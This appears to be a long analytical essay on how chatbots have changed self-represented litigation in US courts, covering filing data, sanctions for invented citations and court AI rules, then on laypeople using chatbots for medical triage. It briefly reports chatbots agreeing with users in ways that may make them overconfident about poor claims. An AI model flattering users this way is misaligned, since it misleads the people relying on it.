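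Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase in lawsuits. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so they have no comparable group without AI and can only compare the years since 2022 with the long stable period before.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. Federal agencies also cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left people to bring their own claims. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says nobody has shown that AI leads to lawsuits that would not otherwise have been filed.

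A weakness of the debt explanation is that people sued over debts are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. The loss of federal enforcement fits the growth in plaintiffs better and may explain part of the large jump in 2025, but filings had already risen well above their old average in 2023 and 2024.

Self-represented filings also rose less during earlier hard times. Georgetown Law puts the increase at 42% between 2008 and 2012, while Law360 Pulse puts it at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. In 2025, filings were 79% above the earlier average. AI is therefore probably the main cause, with the economy and politics adding to the increase, though these data cannot show how much each contributed.

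Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors because they can wrongly flag people who write English as a second language, and it objects that the published test of Pangram did not use legal texts. Pangram falsely flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely resolves the second objection because those were legal texts. This result does less to resolve the first, because lawyers wrote many of the complaints. The response also incorrectly describes all 1,600 complaints as filed by people representing themselves.

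### Do AI-written complaints do worse?

Shah and Levy found little sign that judges are dismissing more cases, as they should be if chatbots encouraged people to bring hopeless ones. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) tried to separate AI-written complaints from the rest and got a less favourable result. The study used 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs from fiscal years 2018 to 2025, all from two categories where self-representation had grown strongly. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features that earlier research links to AI text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary.

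Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson measured how much the share of high scores rose after its release. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote from scratch instead of filling in a court form, the share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

The high-scoring complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.4 in the others. But among freely written complaints filed since ChatGPT's release whose cases had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the 406 high-scoring ones and 53.6% of the 1,911 others. Cases with high-scoring complaints also ended more often before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs won so rarely in either group that the difference in wins is not statistically significant.

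Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons. A chatbot may add citations and formal language without supplying the specific facts that a federal complaint needs. Easier drafting may lead people to file weaker cases. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which may make people overconfident about poor claims. The study cannot separate these explanations, and it does not show that using AI made any particular person's chances worse.

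Part of the gap could also come from how the study handles time. AI-style writing became more common each year, so flagged complaints are newer on average. A new case that has already ended must have ended quickly, and quick endings are often dismissals. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by following every case for 180 days, though they could not separate AI users from others. The two results are compatible, because self-represented cases as a whole may be about as strong as before while those written with AI do somewhat worse.

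### More filings and more misuse

Neither study counted invented citations, though Shah and Levy list that as future work. A rise in AI-written lawsuits therefore isn't evidence of a rise in false ones, and people who use a chatbot to bring an honest claim are doing nothing wrong.

The recorded errors are also few compared with the number of lawsuits. Even if all 885 entries involving self-represented litigants came from the 41,490 federal cases of fiscal 2025, they would equal about 2% of those cases, and they actually come from several years and many kinds of court. There could be far more unrecorded errors, but Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

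A court decision often leaves it unclear whether the litigant knew that a citation was false. The clearest candidates for misuse are vexatious litigants, people who sue repeatedly without good grounds. By about March 2026, US judges had fined at least 24 self-represented litigants in cases involving AI, and Charlotin said in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that many of them were also vexatious. Vexatious litigants do not seem typical of those who use AI. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared there before, compared with 70% of the other complaints.

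Honest filings still take up courts' time. Shah and Levy counted the documents and events recorded in the first six months of each case. For self-represented cases, the average rose from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 in spring 2025. It also rose in cases where the parties had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, so amateurs are not the only source of the extra work. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed one self-represented lawsuit, remarking that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court".

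Other filings have become easier to deal with. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on how lawyers and litigants should rely on legal AI, notes that AI can make an otherwise incoherent filing understandable. An observer of employment cases in Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports "better pleadings" and more informed responses, though judges have also warned or sanctioned workers for false citations.

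Law360 Pulse describes two cases, both brought without lawyers, that turned out very differently. Nan Zhong, a software manager, asked about 80 lawyers and legal organisations to help him sue universities that had rejected his son, but none would take the cases. He and his son used AI to write the complaints, and they have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. In the other case, a woman filed five or six very long amended complaints, which the opposing lawyer believes she wrote with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. That lawyer thought she would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

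Invented citations may be getting rarer. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. The most recent figures may grow as Charlotin finds older decisions, but he largely credits better models and tools for the decline. If he is right, improvements by AI companies have reached self-represented litigants too.

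Anyone can also use the free Citation Lookup tool that Hicks describes to check whether a case exists. It is harder to notice that a real case does not support the argument or was overturned by a higher court, or that the draft gives up a point the litigant needed. Hicks reports that even the strongest models make such mistakes. A lawyer who knows the case has some chance of catching them. It is unknown whether self-represented litigants can, since *From Process to Evidence* found no research on how well they judge AI-written legal text.

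## Which court rules reach people without a lawyer?

Judges can police what people file without a licensing board. In US federal civil cases, the main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which binds whoever signs a document. Lawyers sign for their clients, and people without a lawyer must sign for themselves. By filing the document, the signer certifies that its legal arguments are based on existing law or on a reasonable argument for changing it. They certify this only to the best of their knowledge, but they must first have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Someone who copies a case from a chatbot without looking it up will struggle to show that they made such an inquiry.

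The committee that wrote the 1983 version of Rule 11 applied the same standard to people without lawyers but let judges consider their circumstances, including the lack of legal advice. But a federal appeals court held in 1994 that judges may consider whether a litigant can afford a penalty but may not excuse people simply because they have no lawyer, according to Prison Legal News' *Pro Se Litigants Subject to Rule 11 Sanctions*. The rule is harder on self-represented litigants in one respect, because a judge may fine them for a baseless legal argument but may not fine a client whose lawyer makes the same argument.

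Lawyers can face professional discipline as well as Rule 11 sanctions. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut fined a lawyer $3,500 for a brief with AI-generated errors and referred him to a grievance committee. Such committees have no power over self-represented litigants, who also don't have to take the regular training that most states require of lawyers. At most, a judge can order them to take a course after a bad filing. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Standing Order Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists education programmes among the possible penalties for unsupported filings.

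### From a warning to a ban on new filings

The mildest response is a warning. In October 2025, a judge of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the US government, found invented cases in two emergency motions. She reminded the self-represented plaintiff to at least confirm that his authorities exist, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI. A warning suits someone who honestly trusted a chatbot, because they now know better, and it makes a repeat harder to excuse. Paul Kimmel, who was defending himself in a federal case in Michigan, was warned in August 2025 but kept submitting misleading filings. By December he owed $2,900, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025).

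A court can also strike a filing, which means disregarding it as if nobody had submitted it. An Arizona court did this in a dispute between siblings over their mother's estate, after finding six inaccurate citations in the opening brief of the sibling who had no lawyer. It also ordered him to pay his sibling's legal fees, as Mealey's *Arizona Court Hits Pro Se Appellant With Attorney Fees For AI Errors* (2026) reports.

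Under Rule 11, judges acting on their own initiative can impose a fine payable to the court. They can award the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent files a motion, which the opponent must first send to the other side and then wait 21 days. If the other side withdraws or corrects the challenged document in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. People who relied on a false citation by mistake can therefore fix it without paying, provided they understand the motion they were sent.

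Judges often award less than opponents ask for. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach suing an Oklahoma school district, cited fictitious cases in a motion accusing the district's lawyers of misconduct. The district asked for $7,000, and the judge fined him $500, Bloomberg Government reports. By then, Brownfield had spent $1,800 on a certificate course about hallucination and ethical AI. In a Mississippi case, a judge made a self-represented plaintiff pay Amazon's costs of responding to fabricated citations.

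A court can end a self-represented litigant's case by dismissing it. In *Leslie v. IQ Data International*, which is listed in Charlotin's database, a federal court in Georgia permanently dismissed a self-represented litigant's action in November 2024 but imposed no fine. A court can dismiss a case without any finding of misconduct. In *Santree v. Hines*, a North Carolina appeals court suspected that the self-represented defendant had used AI but did not need to decide whether he had. He had cited no relevant authority, so under the ordinary rules for appeals he had abandoned his arguments, and the court dismissed his appeal.

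Judges sometimes dismiss a case even though the plaintiff has a lawyer. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon lawsuit in which the evidence suggested that the client, a "serial self-represented litigator", had helped prepare false briefs. The judge fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and permanently dismissed the claims.

A court can require people who file repeatedly to get permission before filing anything new. The best-known US examples predate chatbots. In 1989, the Supreme Court told its clerk to refuse further fee-free petitions of a certain type from Jessie McDonald, who had made 73 filings since 1971. A year later, in *De Long v. Hennessey*, the federal appeals court for the western states set conditions for orders restricting a person's filings. The judge must give the person a chance to object, list the filings that justify the order, find those filings frivolous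 or harassing, and make the restriction no wider than the problem requires.

These conditions protect honest litigants but make the remedy slow, and an order against one person does not stop that person's friends from filing similar suits. The plaintiff behind the largest award in Charlotin's database sued over rights to single-character internet addresses such as "a.com". He said he was training five other people to use AI to bring similar suits, and at least two other plaintiffs later sued one of the same companies.

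Unlike fines, striking a filing, dismissing a case or restricting future filings works on people with no money. These sanctions also do the most damage to someone who has a good claim but relied on an unreliable chatbot.

British courts have similar powers. In *Harber v Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), a woman appealing against a tax penalty without a lawyer gave the tribunal nine invented decisions. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false and did not know how to check, and it did not penalise her for the citations. She lost her appeal because she had no reasonable excuse for failing to tell the tax authority that she owed capital gains tax. Judges in England and Wales can make civil restraint orders against persistent offenders, who then need a judge's permission to file. The three grades of order range from covering further applications in one case to covering all claims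 in the courts the order names.

### Rules written for AI

Since 2023, some US courts have added rules specifically about AI, and most of these rules also bind people without lawyers. The rules vary much more in what they require than in whom they cover.

In 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule that would have made lawyers and self-represented litigants certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text. The court dropped the plan in June 2024 after largely negative comments, eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Certification Rule* (2024) reports. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) later explained in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the court had thought its existing rules were strong enough to deter misconduct.

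That reasoning fits lawyers better than amateurs. The rule Elrod gives as an example lets appeals courts discipline attorneys, and the court reminded "counsel" to check their filings in the notice it published instead of a new rule. The court's inherent power to punish abuse covers everyone, but a person without a lawyer is unlikely to know about it.

In *Fletcher*, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations, and Elrod wrote that the problem "is getting worse—not better". The certificate might not have prevented those fabrications. The Western District of North Carolina has required one since June 2024, but Berman reports that in August 2026 the court was still dealing with a lawyer whose filings contained fabricated quotations and who had forgotten the certificate.

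The North Carolina order is among the stricter ones. According to Ropes & Gray, it bans the use of AI in research for court filings, except AI built into four named legal research services, and requires filers to certify that every statement and citation has been verified. The exception helps lawyers most because they are the main customers of these services.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina has been more lenient than its order. In *Mayar v. United States Department of State* (2025), an Afghan mother and son sought a court order to help three relatives get visas. They had used AI for translation and did not know about the certificate. The government asked the judge to strike their motion because it had lacked the certificate, even though they had since supplied one. He refused, calling the certificate a "shield" to protect the court from false citations,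 not a "sword" against otherwise valid filings. He also suggested that common sense should have led the government to contact the family first. The family lost the motion on other grounds. At about the same time, a federal court in Georgia struck a self-represented plaintiff's motion over a missing certificate, according to Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiffs' Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (2025).

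Elsewhere, the rules depend on which judge gets the case. Yeary (2026), a lawyer who surveyed these orders, describes a "patchwork" in which one judge in New York wants a detailed account of how the filer checked the AI's work and one in Texas wants a certificate at the start of the case. Judge Boyko of Ohio bans AI for both lawyers and self-represented litigants, though the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Court’s Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* exempts results from ordinary search engines. Since Google now puts AI-written answers above its results, an amateur could easily misjudge where the exemption ends.

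On 27 May 2026, a federal judge in Orlando issued the *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026). Every filing in the case must contain one of two set statements, copied word for word and made under penalty of perjury. Filers who used AI must describe how they used it and swear that they personally read every case. The order gave both sides ten days to withdraw earlier filings they were unsure about.

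A day later, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) took the opposite approach. It amended Rule 2.515, which covers signatures in state courts, so that every signer now represents that the legal authorities in a document "exist and are accurately cited". The court expressly applied the amendment to people without lawyers and listed penalties from a reprimand to dismissal. In a companion order, it prohibited local courts from requiring disclosure of AI use or their own certificates, because several had created conflicting duties. Local courts may still warn and educate people.

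The Florida rule does not mention AI, so nobody has to work out whether a spelling checker counts as AI. But it is stricter than Rule 11 in one way, because its new clause on citations has no "best of their knowledge" qualification. That qualification applies only when signers vouch that there are good grounds for the document. Under a literal reading, an honest person who checked carefully and still missed a false citation has broken the rule. Judges can decline to penalise them, since under the rule courts "may" impose sanctions but don't have to.

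New York also chose not to require disclosure. The New York State Unified Court System (2026) describes Part 161, in force since June, as a rule for attorneys. But the accompanying model text covers "an attorney or party", as quoted in Pospis Law's *New York Courts’ New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026).

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Disclosure of AI use |
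|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Every signer | A reasonable inquiry before filing | No |
| Fifth Circuit proposal (dropped) | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | A certificate that the filer used no generative AI or that a human checked its text | Yes |
| Western District of North Carolina | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | No AI in research outside four services, and verified citations | Through the certificate |
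| Orlando federal judge's order | Everyone filing in the case | A sworn statement in set words | Yes |
| Judge Boyko, Ohio | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | No AI, apart from search engines | Not applicable |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Every signer | Authorities that exist and are accurately cited | No, and local courts may not ask |
| New York Part 161 | Lawyers, and parties under the model text | A careful review for fabricated material | No |

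### Fines are rare, and their effect is unclear

Bloomberg Government reports that US judges had fined at least 24 self-represented litigants by March 2026, more than half of them since December. Fines have increased sharply, but most self-represented litigants still paid nothing. In February, Elrod found 239 US decisions about lawyers in Charlotin's database. If entries for self-represented litigants outnumbered those by the usual three to two, there were about 360, and judges had fined roughly one litigant in fifteen.

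The largest award, more than $66,000, went to the companies that the "a.com" plaintiff had sued. Their lawyers had asked for more than $210,000. The plaintiff had kept filing false citations after apologising for earlier ones, and the judge found that he had acted in bad faith, so the award is a poor guide to what an ordinary litigant risks. The risk seems small in New York's state courts. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases over a year in which judges responded to false material with warnings or sanctions. Six involved self-represented litigants, none of whom received a large fine.

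Other courts have since been less forgiving. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge in Chicago fined a self-represented plaintiff $5,000 for a string of false citations. That is twice what the lawyer in *Fletcher* had to pay, although the Fifth Circuit found she had also been evasive about using AI. In August, a California appeals court ordered a couple without a lawyer to pay their opponents' fees for the whole appeal, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

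There is no good evidence that any of this deters self-represented litigants. Kimmel carried on after a warning. The "a.com" plaintiff responded to the $66,000 award with a 456-page appeal brief. Most of it consisted of motions he had already filed, and the judge had criticised at least two of those for invented citations. But stubborn people like these are the ones who end up in reported decisions, which don't record the litigant who reads about a fine and then checks a citation.

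Lawyers' record is discouraging too. Rodriguez (2026), a professor at Brooklyn Law School, writes that *Mata* was meant as a warning, yet federal courts have since seen an "alarming rise" in lawyers' use of fictitious AI output. Yeary considers modest fines "wholly insufficient" and wants harsher ones. But higher fines would do little to stop first-time litigants who do not know that chatbots invent cases.

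Doubts about Rule 11 are older than AI. The committee rewrote the rule in 1983 because it had "not been effective in deterring abuses", and made sanctions mandatory. Ten years later, the committee added the 21-day period for corrections and let judges decide again whether to impose sanctions.

Recorded cases fell during 2026 as fines and AI orders increased. Charlotin credits better AI tools rather than deterrence, and better tools would also explain any fall among people who have never heard of the fines. A researcher could test the effect of Florida's rule by comparing false citations in its state courts before and after June 2026 with those in a state whose rules did not change. Better tools should affect both states, so a larger fall in Florida would suggest that the rule helped.

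### Fair access and other people's time

The argument for leniency starts with *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held a prisoner's handwritten complaint to less stringent standards than a lawyer's. Judges have since read filings by people without a lawyer liberally, looking for a valid claim even when the wording is clumsy. Brownfield relied on this tradition when he asked a second judge to cancel his $500 fine, but the judge refused.

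Reading a filing liberally helps a judge work out what a person meant, but it can't fix a citation to a case that doesn't exist. Appeals courts in two large states have recently refused to make an exception for people without a lawyer who cite invented cases. The Arizona Court of Appeals holds self-represented litigants to the same standards as attorneys. In California, *Sheerer v. Panas* extended the state's case law on AI citations to self-represented litigants in March 2026, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Sanctions*.

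A stronger objection is that AI orders might discourage self-represented litigants from using AI at all, as some legal scholars told Law360 in early 2024 (*Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*). For people who cannot afford a lawyer, a chatbot may be the only help available, and some may never file without it. The World Justice Project ranks the United States 112th of 143 countries for accessible and affordable civil justice. Federal judge Gabriel Fuentes of Chicago withdrew his AI order as slightly burdensome and no longer necessary, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

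The filings also burden the people who have to answer them. The Orlando order calls the cost "asymmetric" because a false filing is easy to produce and expensive to check. A lawyer at Fisher Phillips, a firm that defends employers, estimated that such cases cost 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. Another defence lawyer said she got responses to her filings within an hour. Both lawyers have an interest in presenting these plaintiffs as a nuisance, and their figures cover all the extra motions and demands, not just false citations. Still, the opponent is sometimes a brother or a small landlord who pays a lawyer by the hour.

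A duty to make sure that cited cases exist seems fair to both sides. Checking takes minutes with a free search tool, and the duty does not stop anyone from using AI to understand a contract or structure an argument. A ban on AI burdens honest amateurs far more, and dishonest ones can ignore it. Certificates fall between the two. They can alert a person to a risk they had not heard of, but they also give a well-funded opponent a new technicality to exploit, as the government tried to do with the Mayars. Florida's version avoids both problems, though it would be fairer with an explicit allowance for honest mistakes.

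### Checking citations without a threat

The most promising way to control mistaken reliance is to catch the error before anyone acts on it. Electronic filing systems could look up each citation in a public database of decisions and show the filer which ones were not found. The Free Law Project already has a free lookup tool, and Charlotin advertises his own automated checker, PelAIkan, in *AI Hallucination Cases*. But courts still mostly leave the checking to filers, opponents and judges' staff.

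A court that ran such a check would have to decide what to do when a citation is not in the database. Rejecting the document could make someone miss a deadline because of a gap in the database. A better option would be to treat a flagged citation the way Rule 11 treats an unsigned paper. The clerk accepts the paper, and the court strikes it only if the filer does not promptly correct it.

The software would also miss false quotations and false rulings attributed to real cases, which Elrod observes are now common. The Connecticut lawyer had checked in Lexis that every case in his brief existed, but he still filed made-up quotations. The judge in that case expected "human-based verification" of every authority, whether or not the signer is a lawyer. A clean result from a court's software would therefore not excuse a litigant who had never opened the cases.

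Reading a case is also harder for someone without legal training, and courts offer only limited help. The *Pro Se Litigant Guide* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina explains how to file a lawsuit, warns about Rule 11 and links to the AI order, but the Mayars still did not know about the certificate. Court staff may not give legal advice. After the other side responds, litigants have 14 days to return a form asking for a free volunteer lawyer, who helps them negotiate a settlement and leaves if the talks fail. By then, they have already written and filed the complaint alone. Law schools including Cornell, New York University and Stanford use AI tools to teach people on low incomes about their rights and how to conduct a case. This teaching could reach some litigants earlier.

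## What happens when patients use AI without a clinician?

When someone with chest pain asks a chatbot for advice and then decides to stay in bed, nobody reviews that decision, whereas a judge or an opponent can look up a false citation in a court filing before it does any harm. The harm to patients depends on how many people act on a chatbot's advice without seeing a doctor, and on how good their decisions are.

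### How many people ask, and how many stay at home

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%), though search engines now often also show an AI-written answer. About 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care for a physical problem.

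Most users wanted a quick answer. But 19% named the cost of seeing a doctor as a major reason for using a chatbot, and 18% had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment (38% among users under 30). For some of these people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a web search or no advice at all, so judging the chatbot only against a good doctor would be unfair.

In KFF's poll, 58% of people who asked a chatbot about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or another provider, as did 42% of those who asked about their mental health. Many of those who didn't follow up had nothing wrong that needed a visit.

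In late 2025, Gallup and the non-profit West Health asked Americans whether there had been a time when they did not see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports that 14% of those who had recently used AI for health advice said yes. The question's wording is from West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*.

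Raynes and Maese project this to about 14 million adults, which looks too high. They report that 25% of Americans have used AI for health advice, and 14% of a quarter of the country's roughly 267 million adults is about 9 million. Gallup may have defined recent users more broadly for this question, because 2,407 of a little over 5,500 people answered it. Under either estimate, millions of people skipped a visit within a month.

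Skipping a doctor's visit may do no harm. An assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks told PBS that she uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether an ailment is worth taking time off for an appointment. If she has a cold, she loses nothing by staying at work. In the Gallup survey, 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, while 11% said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Neither group can be sure it was right, and someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot about a lump would probably report being satisfied.

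### A trial with 1,298 people

To test how good such decisions are, researchers need cases with known answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used ten in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors drafted the cases and agreed unanimously on how urgently each patient needed care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

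Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient at home in up to two scenarios. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's open-weight Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

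When the researchers gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, but the groups did not differ significantly in deciding where to go for help. In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The results support that conclusion only for naming conditions. Deciding where to go matters more for safety, because a person can call an ambulance for a brain haemorrhage without knowing what it is called.

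No group did well. Overall, participants chose the right level of care 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and they tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

### "Suddenly"

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain that can kill within hours. Bean and colleagues report that two participants described the case to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. The other left that out, and GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room.

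A sudden onset is one of the main signs that separate this kind of bleed from a migraine, so it was right for that word to change the answer, although the researchers present this as an example of inconsistency. A doctor would have asked how the headache started. The participant who left out the sudden onset had read about it in the scenario but, without medical training, had no reason to think it mattered more than the other details. GPT-4o also made a medical mistake, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention however it began.

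Across the trial, information got lost in both directions. The models named a relevant condition much less often when they had to rely on what participants told them:

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Right level of care from the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
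| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Information was lost a second time between the models' replies and participants' final answers. A relevant condition came up in at least 65% of conversations but in only about a third of final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

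Poor communication explains less of the failure to choose the right level of care. The models were wrong more than four times in ten even when given the full scenario, so perfect communication would still have left many participants with bad advice.

The researchers also tested two cheaper ways to check a chatbot before release. The first was medical exam questions, but the models' scores on these were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. The second was to have a language model play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much more often than the real participants did, and they struggled with different scenarios than real people did. A company that tests its health chatbot only on exams and simulated patients could therefore miss serious problems that real patients would have.

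In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, says AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". That was a fair verdict on the models of 2024. Current models are far stronger on written medical cases, so the 94.9% and especially the 56.3% figures are out of date. It is less clear that people now get more out of using them, because even a better model cannot use a symptom the user doesn't mention.

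The participants were also healthy people earning £2.25 for an online task. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The scenarios covered common conditions, which favors the control group because the health service's website explains those well. Bean and colleagues acknowledge the results might differ for rare diseases.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

If people leave out important symptoms, the AI could ask about them. Google tested this on users of its Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied 13,917 people who wanted to discuss their symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini model. One version let users lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed users, much as a doctor takes a patient's history,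 before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

Some participants also reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and the researchers counted the AI's list as correct if that diagnosis was among its first five entries. The versions that interviewed users were about 28% more accurate on average than the version that let users lead. On 517 cases, the AI's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who had read the same conversations. Those clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the result does not show that the chatbot is more accurate than a doctor who sees the patient.

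The interviews seem to fix much of the first loss in the Oxford trial but may do nothing for the second. Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list of five possible diagnoses, not what the user did afterwards, and a list that long may be hard to use for people who struggled to choose between two or three.

An earlier trial tested only that second step. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany a description of symptoms that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw a ready-made answer from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again.

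Ada's answer raised the share of right decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's answer made no difference (54.8% before and 54.2% after). The researchers had given ChatGPT the whole description, so forgotten symptoms cannot explain why its answer didn't help. In interviews alongside the trial, some people criticised generic responses, and some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. The trial took place in March 2024, so it is also weak evidence about current chatbots. But it shows that software can improve laypeople's decisions if it gives sound advice in a form they can use.

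Google's later study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that guides people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Google offered the study to 5,960 US adults on its Google Health app. People who used the guided versions more often said they felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive than the ordinary chatbot's and about equally safe.

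Because the control group also used a chatbot, the study cannot show that using AI is better than not using it. Its participants were preparing to see a doctor, who could correct a wrong answer. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, has the same limitation, because researchers randomised access to a chatbot as patients booked their appointments. Such trials are easier to justify ethically, but they leave out people who decide not to see a doctor.

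Companies now also sell chatbots specifically for health. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. The test used written cases and no real users, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some of these failures come from how researchers set up the tests. The 51.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health tells people with real emergencies to wait, but it is still worrying for a product that people consult when deciding whether to go to hospital.

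None of the newer studies measured whether a current chatbot leads people at home to the right level of care. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review published in September 2026, found that experiments and surveys on self-diagnosis relied largely on what people said they would do rather than what they did. The best evidence on decisions therefore still comes from studies of 2024 models. I expect a repeat of the Oxford trial with current models would give better results, especially on the level of care, but we can't assume that the gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs with a user has closed.

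### Doctors with the same kind of tool

Doctors, too, can gain little from an AI that outperforms them. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays, although it outperformed them on its own.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Forty-six licensed physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with help from a model. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were incorrect. The physicians became more accurate with the model's help, but even licensed physicians relied on it when they should not have.

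Medical students gained far more from using a language model than the laypeople in the Oxford trial did. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right and those without got 32.4%. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model found the diagnosis and none of the others did.

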